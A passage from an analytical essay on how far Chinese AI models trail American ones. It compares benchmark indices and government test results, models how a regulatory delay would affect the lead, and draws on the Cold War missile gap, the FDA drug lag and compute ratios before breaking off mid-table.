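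| Kimi scores 145.05, and o3 dates from its announcement | o3 (December 2024) | 10.5 |
| Kimi is at the bottom of its error band, 142.80 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 7.4 |
| Kimi is at the top of its error band, 146.99 | o3-pro (June 2025) | 4.9 |

The error bands of Kimi and o3 overlap a good deal, so the tests don't firmly establish that o3 was the better model. The choice between o3's announcement and release dates matters more here than the statistical error. The announcement date is probably better for judging what American labs could build, and the release date is better for judging what people could buy.

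An analyst also has to decide whether to match a score with the nearest American model above it or below it. Matched with the nearest one below, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi lags by 7.4 months even at its best estimate. scaling01 points out that matching upwards understates the lag and matching downwards overstates it, and prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. However, a trend line hides sudden changes of pace.

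A model's lag can differ from its country's. In the same table, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 25 July 2025 has 145.26 points, slightly more than Kimi, so a Chinese lab had already reached Kimi's level 3.3 months after o3. The best Chinese score then barely changed for the rest of the year, while the best American score rose to 154. Kimi's 6.7-month lag therefore consists of about three months in which China was catching up and more than three in which its top score barely changed.

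### Looking back and looking ahead

All of these figures are backward-looking, so they leave out how far the leader has gone since.

The backward-looking gap and the trend lines give different results for Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, which was announced on 16 July 2026. Using early test results, scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch's scale at 155.5, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. That makes the backward-looking gap 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the trend lines give 6.1 months.

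However, Anthropic had already announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its score at about 161. If the Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model will reach 161 around 7 March 2027, which would be 11 months after Mythos Preview and just under eight months after Kimi K3. The 90% band for that date runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Extending Moonshot's own trend instead of the whole country's gives 23 December 2026.

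Mythos Preview does not affect the backward-looking gap. Kimi K3 was far behind Mythos Preview and would still be matched with the OpenAI models from February and March if Anthropic had never built it. A leader can therefore make a large advance without lengthening its lead as people usually measure it.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At the frontier's usual pace, a gap of 8 points should correspond to nearly seven months. The mismatch probably arises because a big new release at the top widens the gap in points at once, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

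A defence ministry would want to know the forward-looking gap. Headlines use the backward-looking gap mainly because it is much easier to estimate, as it requires no assumption about how fast anyone will improve.

### What the government testers found

Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In Epoch's summer 2026 scores, GLM-5.2 has 152.72 points. The first American model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which gives a gap of just under seven months. The two estimates are within a month of each other, which is reassuring because the organisations used different sets of benchmarks.

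Earlier in the year, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute, the other main government tester, estimated a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Together these results suggest that the gap narrowed somewhat in the first half of 2026, but they are weak evidence of how much, since one strong or disappointing model can shift a single estimate by two months.

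CAISI's tests are more trustworthy than the usual published scores. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced some of Zhipu's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. It also ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards off, which members of the public can't do, because refusals would make the models look less able than they are. In hacking, the gap between what an ordinary user can get out of an American model and out of GLM-5.2 may well be smaller than the gap CAISI measured, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards.

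### Why 2.7% and half a year can both be right

Stanford HAI's 2.7% gap can amount to a six-month lead, depending on how fast scores rise. If the best score rises by 5.4% a year, a 2.7% lead equals six months.

Percentages also depend on where the makers of a scale put its zero. In Epoch's summer scores, Claude Fable 5 has 161.00 points and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 has 152.72, about 5% less. If Epoch had added 1,000 points to every model's score, GLM-5.2 would be less than 1% behind, but the gap in months would be the same.

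Easy tests shrink the percentage gap further, because two models that can answer nearly every question will have similar scores however much their abilities differ. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview are an example.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
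| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The average will show a near tie if it gives most weight to the first two rows, but it will show one model with half the other's ability or less if it gives most weight to the last two.

The percentages quoted in newspapers vary widely for these reasons. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the gap fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. By late November the best Chinese model was 28% behind on the Artificial Analysis index. These figures come from different sets of tests, so it makes little sense to compare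 them, and the rise from 3% to 28% doesn't show that China fell sharply behind in seven weeks.

### Choosing the tests

The choice of benchmarks also affects gaps measured in months, and Kimi K3 is the clearest case. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, while the same calculation gave 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's scale. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is particularly good at them.

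In July 2026, informed observers disagreed sharply about how far China trailed the United States in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of building the visible parts of websites. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months. His report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

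Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and scaling01 notes that 24 of them tested vision or agent work, while none tested hacking, chemistry or biology and hardly any tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Fedasiuk had a fair point about programming, where Kimi K3 was close to the frontier, but "caught up" went too far as a claim about AI in general.

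Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, either deliberately or by training on similar tasks. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming benchmarks, which would have put it between three weeks and two months behind. CAISI then tested it on PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, which no developer could have trained on. GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower there than the even older Opus 4.6. Alibaba similarly ranked a preview of its Qwen3.8 Max second only to Fable 5, which NDTV reported as a claim. Companies' own rankings are best read as an upper limit on how good their models are.

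scaling01 found a broader sign of the same thing. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, and on current trends would overtake them in late 2027. On Epoch's index there is no such catch-up. Aiming at the tests is one explanation, and distillation is another. It could also be luck, because the comparison rests on a small number of models from the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

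### One number for uneven skills

A model can be further behind in some skills than in others, which a single overall figure doesn't show. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 a little over four months behind in hacking, compared with six months overall.

The British institute's results suggest a longer lag. It runs models through cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step, and gives them a very large budget. According to scaling01, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on these tests. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the lag was nearly seven months. Both institutes tested the same model on the same kind of work. The most likely reason for the difference is that the British tasks are longer and that GLM-5.2 copes less well with long attacks than with short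 puzzles.

Measurements of a single skill also rest on fewer tests. When CAISI published preliminary results for Kimi K3, it based the hacking score on one benchmark with 41 tasks and warned that the margin of error was wider than for other models. A government that worries mainly about cyberattacks needs to know the gap in hacking skill, which testers measure least precisely.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

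Nearly every estimate uses release dates, but labs don't release models the day they finish them. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to its estimate of the American lead. The adjustment is one analyst's judgment, but its direction is hard to dispute. In July, scaling01 suspected that both American companies had finished stronger models and were holding them back because the legal position was unclear, and thought Kimi K3 would have looked much less impressive beside them.

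The size of the correction can also change. If American labs start holding models longer before release, Chinese models will look closer on public charts, even if nothing has changed inside the labs. An observer who only has release dates can't tell this apart from real Chinese progress.

### When the index itself changes

Epoch re-estimates every model's score as new results come in. Kimi K2 Thinking's score has gone from 145.05 to 145.60 to 146.08, and o3's from 146.76 to 147.27 to 147.10. The gap between them has shrunk from 1.7 points to 1.02, just over the one-point limit within which Epoch counts two models as equal.

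Other models' scores have changed more. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, has gained two points, which is nearly two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The revision also moved Kimi K2 Thinking above Alibaba's Qwen3 models. This is consistent with CAISI (2025), which tested Kimi in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. The 3.3-month lag in the worked example depends on Qwen3 having reached the required score first, so it would no longer hold under the revised scores.

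Artificial Analysis made a bigger change to its method in autumn 2026. The Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. Some of the 18-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November therefore comes from the new method. Tom's Hardware, which reported the change, also attributes the gap to real progress by the American labs.

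### Estimates from autumn 2026

The newest figures mostly agree. Tom's Hardware reported at the end of November that Epoch had put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. In December, 80,000 Hours wrote that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's estimate, before its two-month correction, was also six to seven months, but it comes largely from Epoch, so an error in Epoch's index would affect both.

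Mozilla gave a lower estimate of three to six months in September. It compared frontier models with open-weight models, which is nearly the same as comparing American models with Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could now widen to as much as nine months as Chinese labs lose access to rented American chips and to the outputs of American models. This is a forecast, while ChinaTalk's figure of eight or nine months is a corrected estimate for existing models, so the two figures don't support each other even though they are similar.

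The best available estimate of the backward-looking gap for public models at the end of 2026 is six to seven months, though it could easily be off by two months in either direction. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, barely affects this estimate. The estimate doesn't predict how long a Chinese lab will take to match that model, which will probably be more than seven months if American labs keep improving at their recent pace and Chinese labs don't speed up.

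## How a delay is turned into a lost lead

On 8 June 2026, six days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews of new models, David Sacks argued on television against anything stricter. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) reports that he warned against "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that would have to approve each model, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. He said the United States could lose the race with such an agency because "we're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

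Sacks subtracted the regulatory delay from the lead. If the lead is seven months and a regulator adds a six-month delay, one month is left, and a nine-month approval process would eliminate even his highest estimate of the lead. Amodei relies on the same calculation, though he uses it to argue for slowing down. The calculation could be right, but only under four assumptions.

### What the subtraction takes for granted

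For a delay to become an equal loss of lead, development has to stop completely while the delay lasts. Sacks himself didn't assume this a week earlier. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) quotes him praising the order's change from a 90-day review, in a draft, to a 30-day one, because it let the labs comply without delaying new models. So he thought only the longer review would cause a delay. That makes sense if labs spend about a month on final testing anyway, but then a 90-day review adds two months to the schedule, not three.

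For a delay to become a lost lead, the rival must also keep its speed regardless of what the leader does. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind another and needs less effort to keep pace because the rider in front blocks the wind. If the rider in front slows down, the one behind loses some of that advantage.

The argument also depends on the length of the lead. Sacks put it at three to six months while he was still the White House's "AI czar", according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that the White House later clarified he meant models, and said Chinese chips were one to two years behind. The range for models is three months wide, so the uncertainty in the lead is about as large as the delay from the 90-day review that the White House dropped.

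Finally, each month of lead has to be worth the same. This is the least discussed of the four assumptions and probably the least plausible. If what matters is who reaches some decisive level first, shrinking a lead from seven months to six may hardly change the odds, while shrinking it from one month to none may change them a great deal. If what matters is time to prepare, the value of a month depends on what people do with it. In May 2026, Sacks told an interviewer that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and that Americans should use the time to find and patch flaws in their software (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*). Those six months would be worth very little if nobody did the patching.

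Sacks also applies this calculation inconsistently. 80,000 Hours points out that as AI czar he pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. If every month counts, a month that a rival gains from American chips matters as much as a month that an American lab loses to a review.

Then in September 2026, after Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for slower development, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In the post, which the conservative site Townhall reproduces in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and didn't need anybody's permission to slow down. He added that a slower pace would give the country time for a better conversation about regulation.

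By the June calculation, a voluntary slowdown shortens the lead by as many months as a compulsory one. The two positions can plausibly be reconciled, because a company that slows down by choice can speed up again as soon as a rival gets close, while a company waiting for a regulator can't. Sacks also noted the companies' claim that their lead was widening. But if his reasoning rests on the ability to speed up again, he objects to who controls the delay and how easily they can end it more than to its length.

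### Adding two terms to the sum

A slightly longer formula shows how much depends on the first two assumptions. It is only an illustration, and the inputs below are made up:

Lead lost = T × q × (1 − s)

Here T is the length of the delay in months, q is the share by which the delay slows the leader, and s is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's. If q = 1, the leader's development stops, and if q = 0.5, it runs at half speed.

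The formula comes from comparing how much progress each side misses. Suppose both normally make one month of progress per month. During the delay, the leader misses T × q months. The follower also slows down, but only in the part of its progress that depends on the leader, so it misses T × q × s months. The lead shrinks by the difference, T × q × (1 − s) months.

The table works this out for a seven-month lead and a six-month delay.

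| q | s | Leader's progress in the six months | Follower's progress | Lead left | Delay that would use up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 months | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 months | 6 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 28 months |

The top row subtracts the full delay from the lead. This is the worst case, in which the leader makes no progress during the delay and the follower moves at full speed. In the bottom row, the same six-month delay shortens the lead by a quarter as much.

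"Lead" here means distance, counted in months of normal progress. The published gap between American and Chinese models measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so it would be a poor guide during a delay. In the top row of the table, the follower is one month of progress behind after six months. But the leader passed the follower's level a month before it stopped, which is now seven months ago, so the published gap would still be seven months. A month later, the follower would reach the level where the leader had been stuck, and the published gap would suddenly drop to one month. In the bottom row, the published gap would grow to 8.5 months while the real distance shrank to 5.5. So a government that slowed its labs and relied on the published gap for warning could be caught off guard.

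The formula leaves out several other effects. A follower that is seven months behind can keep learning from models the leader has already released, so s may be close to zero early in a delay and rise as the gap closes. A lab that spends the delay on research or on saving up chips may make up part of the lost time afterwards, which would make q lower over a year than over the delay itself. AI that speeds up AI research would have the opposite effect, because a month lost early would slow all the later months too.

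### What evidence would settle q and s

To estimate q, researchers would need information from inside the labs about when a training run was due to start, when it did start, and how the lab used its chips and staff in between. Release dates wouldn't be enough, because a rule that only holds back finished models will delay every release, even if the lab never stops working on the next model and q is close to zero.

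To estimate s, researchers need a case where the follower loses the leader's help and little else changes. American labs have recently made distillation harder, so the pace of Chinese progress in 2027 should provide evidence about s. But the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips could cut Chinese labs' computing power at about the same time. If Chinese labs slow down, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing American models' outputs from the effect of losing American chips.

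The existing estimates don't give s directly. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely, compared with six or seven now. This suggests following matters a great deal, but the estimate covers how much following has shortened the gap, while s describes how the follower's speed changes once the leader slows.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

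Americans have argued about lags before, and in at least two cases enough evidence came in later to check who was right.

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many people in Washington concluded that the Soviets were pulling ahead. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) says that U.S. intelligence analysts estimated that December that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

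The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap* explains that the "gap" came from comparing the missiles the United States planned to build with estimates of what the Soviet Union might have in future. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, adds in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Soviet numbers mostly showed what Moscow could deploy, not what it was likely to deploy. The Defense Department did not start using a probable figure until January 1960. Subtracting the length of a delay from a country's lead in AI has the same flaw, since it compares the leader at its slowest with a rival at its fastest.

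The most important estimate came out in February 1960. Analysts knew a good deal about the missile from monitored test flights and photographs of the test range, but they had found no launch sites in the field. So they worked out how many missiles Soviet planners would need for purposes such as destroying American bomber bases, and how many one or two factories could make. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), the declassified text, calls the judgment about Soviet goals the "critical feature" of the estimate. The analysts thought that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would let the Soviets do severe damage to the bases, but they saw no sign of the crash programme this would take and settled on 140 to 200.

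*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviet Union reached the level forecast for mid-1960 about two years late, and by mid-1963 it still hadn't reached the level forecast for mid-1961.

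There were signs that the Soviets had fewer missiles than feared. In early 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and couldn't confirm a single operational one outside the test range. A CIA analyst estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find them. But American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, so the estimators refused to conclude that the missiles weren't there. Their caution was reasonable, since the spy plane that the Soviets shot down on 1 May 1960 was on its way to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, which did turn out to be launch sites.

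Satellites did most to settle the matter. One brought back the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 better pictures had shown two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the ICBM programme was practically nonexistent and that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing. In September 1961, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), another declassified estimate, cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, proof that no ICBMs were hidden in Siberia came only with a satellite mission late that year.

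The analysts had been right about the missile but had mistaken its continued testing for preparation for mass deployment. The first Soviet ICBM worked, but it was huge and awkward, and its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design.

In early 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, wrote in a draft note reproduced in the CIA's history that his analysts were on firm ground in discussing the missile's performance but on "very different ground" in discussing how many there were. He said they would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too serious to refuse.

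Anyone can test a Chinese model once it is released, so estimates of how far it trails American models are fairly solid. It is harder to estimate how fast Chinese labs will move next year, or what they would do if American labs slowed down, because that depends on plans and resources outsiders can't see. Subtracting a delay from the American lead requires those harder estimates, but people usually support it with evidence about how far behind current models are.

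Several parties also gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Thielmann notes that the Air Force benefited from inflated estimates and that John F. Kennedy used the gap in his campaign for president. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have, and told his son that it mattered more that Americans believed in Soviet power. None of this proves that anyone in Washington lied. The AI debate also has interested parties. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants to sell more chips to China and has said that the country is "nanoseconds behind". American labs that want lighter rules have a reason to make China look close, and so do Chinese labs that want customers.

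### The drug lag

The other case is closer to what Sacks was talking about, because it concerns the FDA itself.

From 1938 to 1962, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug on safety grounds, and if it didn't, the company could start selling the drug. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused deformities in several thousand babies in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Wardell and Lasagna point out in *Regulation and Drug Development* that the FDA had never approved thalidomide for sale, and that the new requirements wouldn't have prevented such a disaster.

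Henninger's *Drug Lag* reports the economist Sam Peltzman's finding that the average number of effective new drugs fell from 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 a year in the decade after. This before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused the drop, because drug companies might have been running out of ideas.

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compares which new drugs went on sale in each country between 1962 and 1971, and when. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first. A worldwide shortage of ideas for new drugs would have affected Britain too. The difference was extreme in some fields. The Cato Institute's *Rx more regulation or better therapies* reports that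 the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

Critics then estimated how many deaths the delay had caused. Nitrazepam, a sleeping pill, reached the United States in 1971, five years after Britain. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died in the meantime from less safe alternatives. Beta blockers, which protect people who have had a heart attack, reached Europe in 1967 and the United States in 1976. Henninger cites an estimate that they save at least 10,000 lives a year. Nine years at that rate comes to 90,000 deaths, but this sum has the same weakness as Sacks's. It assumes that American doctors would have given the drugs to everyone who could benefit from the day they arrived.

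Delay can also prevent harm, as when the FDA's review spared the United States most of the thalidomide disaster. In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, Wardell (1974) tried to count both the harm that delay prevents and the benefits it withholds, but complained that there were few ways to measure a drug's benefits to a whole population. He found that new drugs had done more harm in Britain than in the United States, but that they caused only a tiny part of all the harm from medicines. He concluded that Britain had gained on balance, partly because it monitored drugs more closely after they went on sale.

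The FDA disagreed. Time's *The Drug Lag* reports that FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt admitted there was a lag but denied that patients had suffered from it, because he thought other countries had no important breakthrough that Americans were missing. By then the two sides agreed about the delay but disagreed about whether it had harmed patients, and the AI debate could easily go the same way.

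The size of the lag depended on how people measured it. A study of 46 drugs that the United States approved in 1985 and 1986 found that 72% of them had been available abroad earlier, by an average of 5.5 years. *The drug lag*, a comparison of the United States and Britain from 1977 to 1987, put the American lag at 1.9 years. Much of the difference probably arises because the larger figure covers only drugs that were late and compares the United States with every foreign market at once. The 1.9-year average includes lags of 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 0.8 years for drugs against infections.

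The lag was the same length in 1983–87 as in 1978–82. But by then 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a much more even split than before. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of the research, found that Sweden and Norway also had long delays, while Britain and West Germany were generally the quickest. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. American reviews then became much faster, and the United States now approves many new drugs before Europe does. So part of the delay came from a shortage of staff, which is easier to fix than delay that comes from reviewing drugs at all.

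The FDA's history gives Sacks his best argument. A review that had a 60-day limit in 1961 had become part of a development process of about twelve years by the 1980s. Schmidt said Congress had held so many hearings to criticise approvals that he had lost count, and officials learned that approving a drug was dangerous for them. Nobody holds a hearing for a patient who died because a drug wasn't available. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure, and a 30-day review might not stay at 30 days, so T in the formula could grow after the law has passed. Political pressure can also shorten reviews. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, within two years of the discovery that it worked against the virus, after patients had campaigned loudly.

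Both claims could be checked. The missile estimate gave a number of launchers and a date, and satellites could count the launchers independently. In the drug debate, the same product went on sale in two countries on two public dates, so researchers could use one country to see what would have happened in the other without its rules.

The claim that "every month counts" is hard to test. Sacks gave a size for the lead, which others can check, but he didn't say how many months of it the US would lose to an FDA for AI, or by when. We also can't observe how America would have done without the rule, and no other country is a close enough substitute. The best alternative would be for forecasters to write down, before a rule takes effect, the scores they expect from the best American and Chinese models a year later, with the rule and without it. Only one of those futures would happen, so half of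 the forecast would remain untested, but it would still be harder to explain away afterwards than the original claim.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Whether a country can accept a delay depends on how much of a lead it wants to keep, as well as on how many months it would lose. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes a trip to Washington on which several people told her that the United States should tighten export controls and block distillation, so that it would be further ahead and more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer beyond, as far as she could tell, "the larger, the better".

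Qian thinks the problem is partly psychological. Evaluations keep finding China months behind, yet commentators keep saying it is catching up. When the frontier models don't support this, the commentators point to China's electricity, engineers or factories, which often have little to do with who builds the best model in the next year. Without a figure, she argues, "get ahead first" can always be used as an argument against any rule that slows AI down.

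Officials' statements give this some support. Sacks told audiences that speed was vital when he thought the lead was three to six months, and again when he thought it was six to nine. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, says that China is "trailing substantially" in a clip that opens the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. He concluded that America should make sure it keeps its lead. If a small lead and a large one both mean that the country must hurry, the size of the lead has little effect on the argument.

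The strongest reply is that it is rational to want a larger lead when nobody knows the size of the current one. The published estimate of the gap could be off by two months, American agencies may not know about every Chinese project, and China might find a shortcut. If being overtaken would be far worse than going too fast, a government should act as though its lead were shorter than the best estimate.

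Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that after the missile gap, the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer than the three or so years in which it had overestimated them. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, forecasters in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. Someone who had concluded in 1961 that official fears were always exaggerated would have been badly wrong by 1970. But because Soviet leaders were trying to match American missiles, the American lead probably helped drive their buildup.

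Uncertainty also doesn't justify an unlimited margin. The best estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is six to seven months. A cautious planner might suppose that this is two months too high and work with a lead of four months. If the planner also assumes that Chinese labs wouldn't slow down at all, a complete six-month halt would put the United States two months behind, which rules it out. Six months at half speed would reduce the lead by three months, to one month. A planner who wanted to keep a two-month lead would allow four months at half speed. These figures depend on the assumptions, and a more pessimistic planner would allow less delay. But the planner still arrives at a specific margin, which should change with the evidence. Better tests of Chinese models should make it smaller, and signs of a hidden project should make it larger.

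## Compute, chip controls and permits

The main reason to expect the American lead in AI to last is that American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones. Compute is also the input that governments can most easily delay, because chips need export licences and data centres need building permits and grid connections. Researchers have tried to estimate how many months a shortage of compute sets back AI development, and their estimates can be used to check calculations about the effects of regulatory delay.

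### Why compute counts for so much

For more than a decade, developers have built better models mainly by using more compute. They need it to train models and to run them for customers, but most of it goes to experiments that test whether a new method works and whether it still works at a larger scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research.

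It is hard for a lab with few chips to make up the difference with better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models (the design behind today's chatbots) and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Some inventions also save more compute the larger the training run, so they help the labs with the most compute most. Chinese labs have found important ways to save compute, but American labs can adopt those too.

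In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that frontier AI depends on energy, talent and compute, and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute".

### Seven to one, ten to one or sixteen to one

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute range from less than 2:1 to about 50:1, mostly because they count different things.

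Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency puts the ratio of total American to Chinese compute at about seven to one, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts it at about ten to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research organisation that works on innovation policy, compared the two countries' top labs instead and estimated a ratio of roughly 16 to one, according to ChinaTalk. The IFP figure counts chips that Chinese labs rent in other countries as Chinese.

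*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, gives the lowest ratio. The highest ratios compare how much compute each country's chip designers produce in a year.

| Source | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1.8 | Capacity in each country's data centres (44% of the world's against about 25%) |
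| Freedom Frequency | 7 | Total national capacity, November 2026 |
| RAND | 10 | Total national capacity, May 2025 |
| ChinaTalk, citing IFP | 16 | Top labs, with chips rented abroad |
| Institute for Progress | 21–49 | Compute made in 2026, with no American sales to China and no smuggling |
| 80,000 Hours | 50 | AI compute that each country makes |

ITIF probably counts all data-centre computing, because its ratio would be impossible if it counted only AI chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie paper on data centres (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), says that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. Even if China had all the rest, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would be about three to one.

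The national and lab ratios are compatible because each country spreads its chips across many companies and uses. If the United States has seven times as much compute as China, and its top labs have 16 times as much as China's top labs, the American labs must hold a share of national compute more than twice as large as the Chinese labs do. The lab ratio is the better guide to who will build the best model, while the national ratio is more useful for judging how much AI each economy can run.

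The production ratios are so high because they leave out the large amount of compute that China uses but doesn't make. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. A fifty-to-one ratio therefore describes the gap China would face if it had to rely only on its own chips, which is far from its current situation.

### From a ratio to months

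IFP estimates that 16 times the compute should, by itself, put American labs about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

Lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

The logarithm counts the doublings in the leader's compute advantage. These should matter because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed to reach a given level halves every 3.25 months, a lab with half the leader's compute can reach that level 3.25 months after the leader. A lab with a sixteenth has to wait for four halvings, which take 13 months.

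By the same arithmetic, halving a country's compute would set it back about 3.25 months. The setback would happen only once, as long as the country's compute then grew as fast as before, and it would build up gradually because labs would keep the models they had already trained. ChinaTalk uses this reasoning to argue that a cap on American labs' compute would shrink the American lead less than people expect.

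These results depend heavily on the 3.25-month halving time, and estimates of that figure differ by a factor of four. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models' training compute with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index and finds a halving time of 2 or 2.9 months, depending on the averaging method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates, of 6, 7.5 and 8 months.

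| Compute ratio | Lead if the halving time is 2 months | 3.25 months | 6 months | 8 months |
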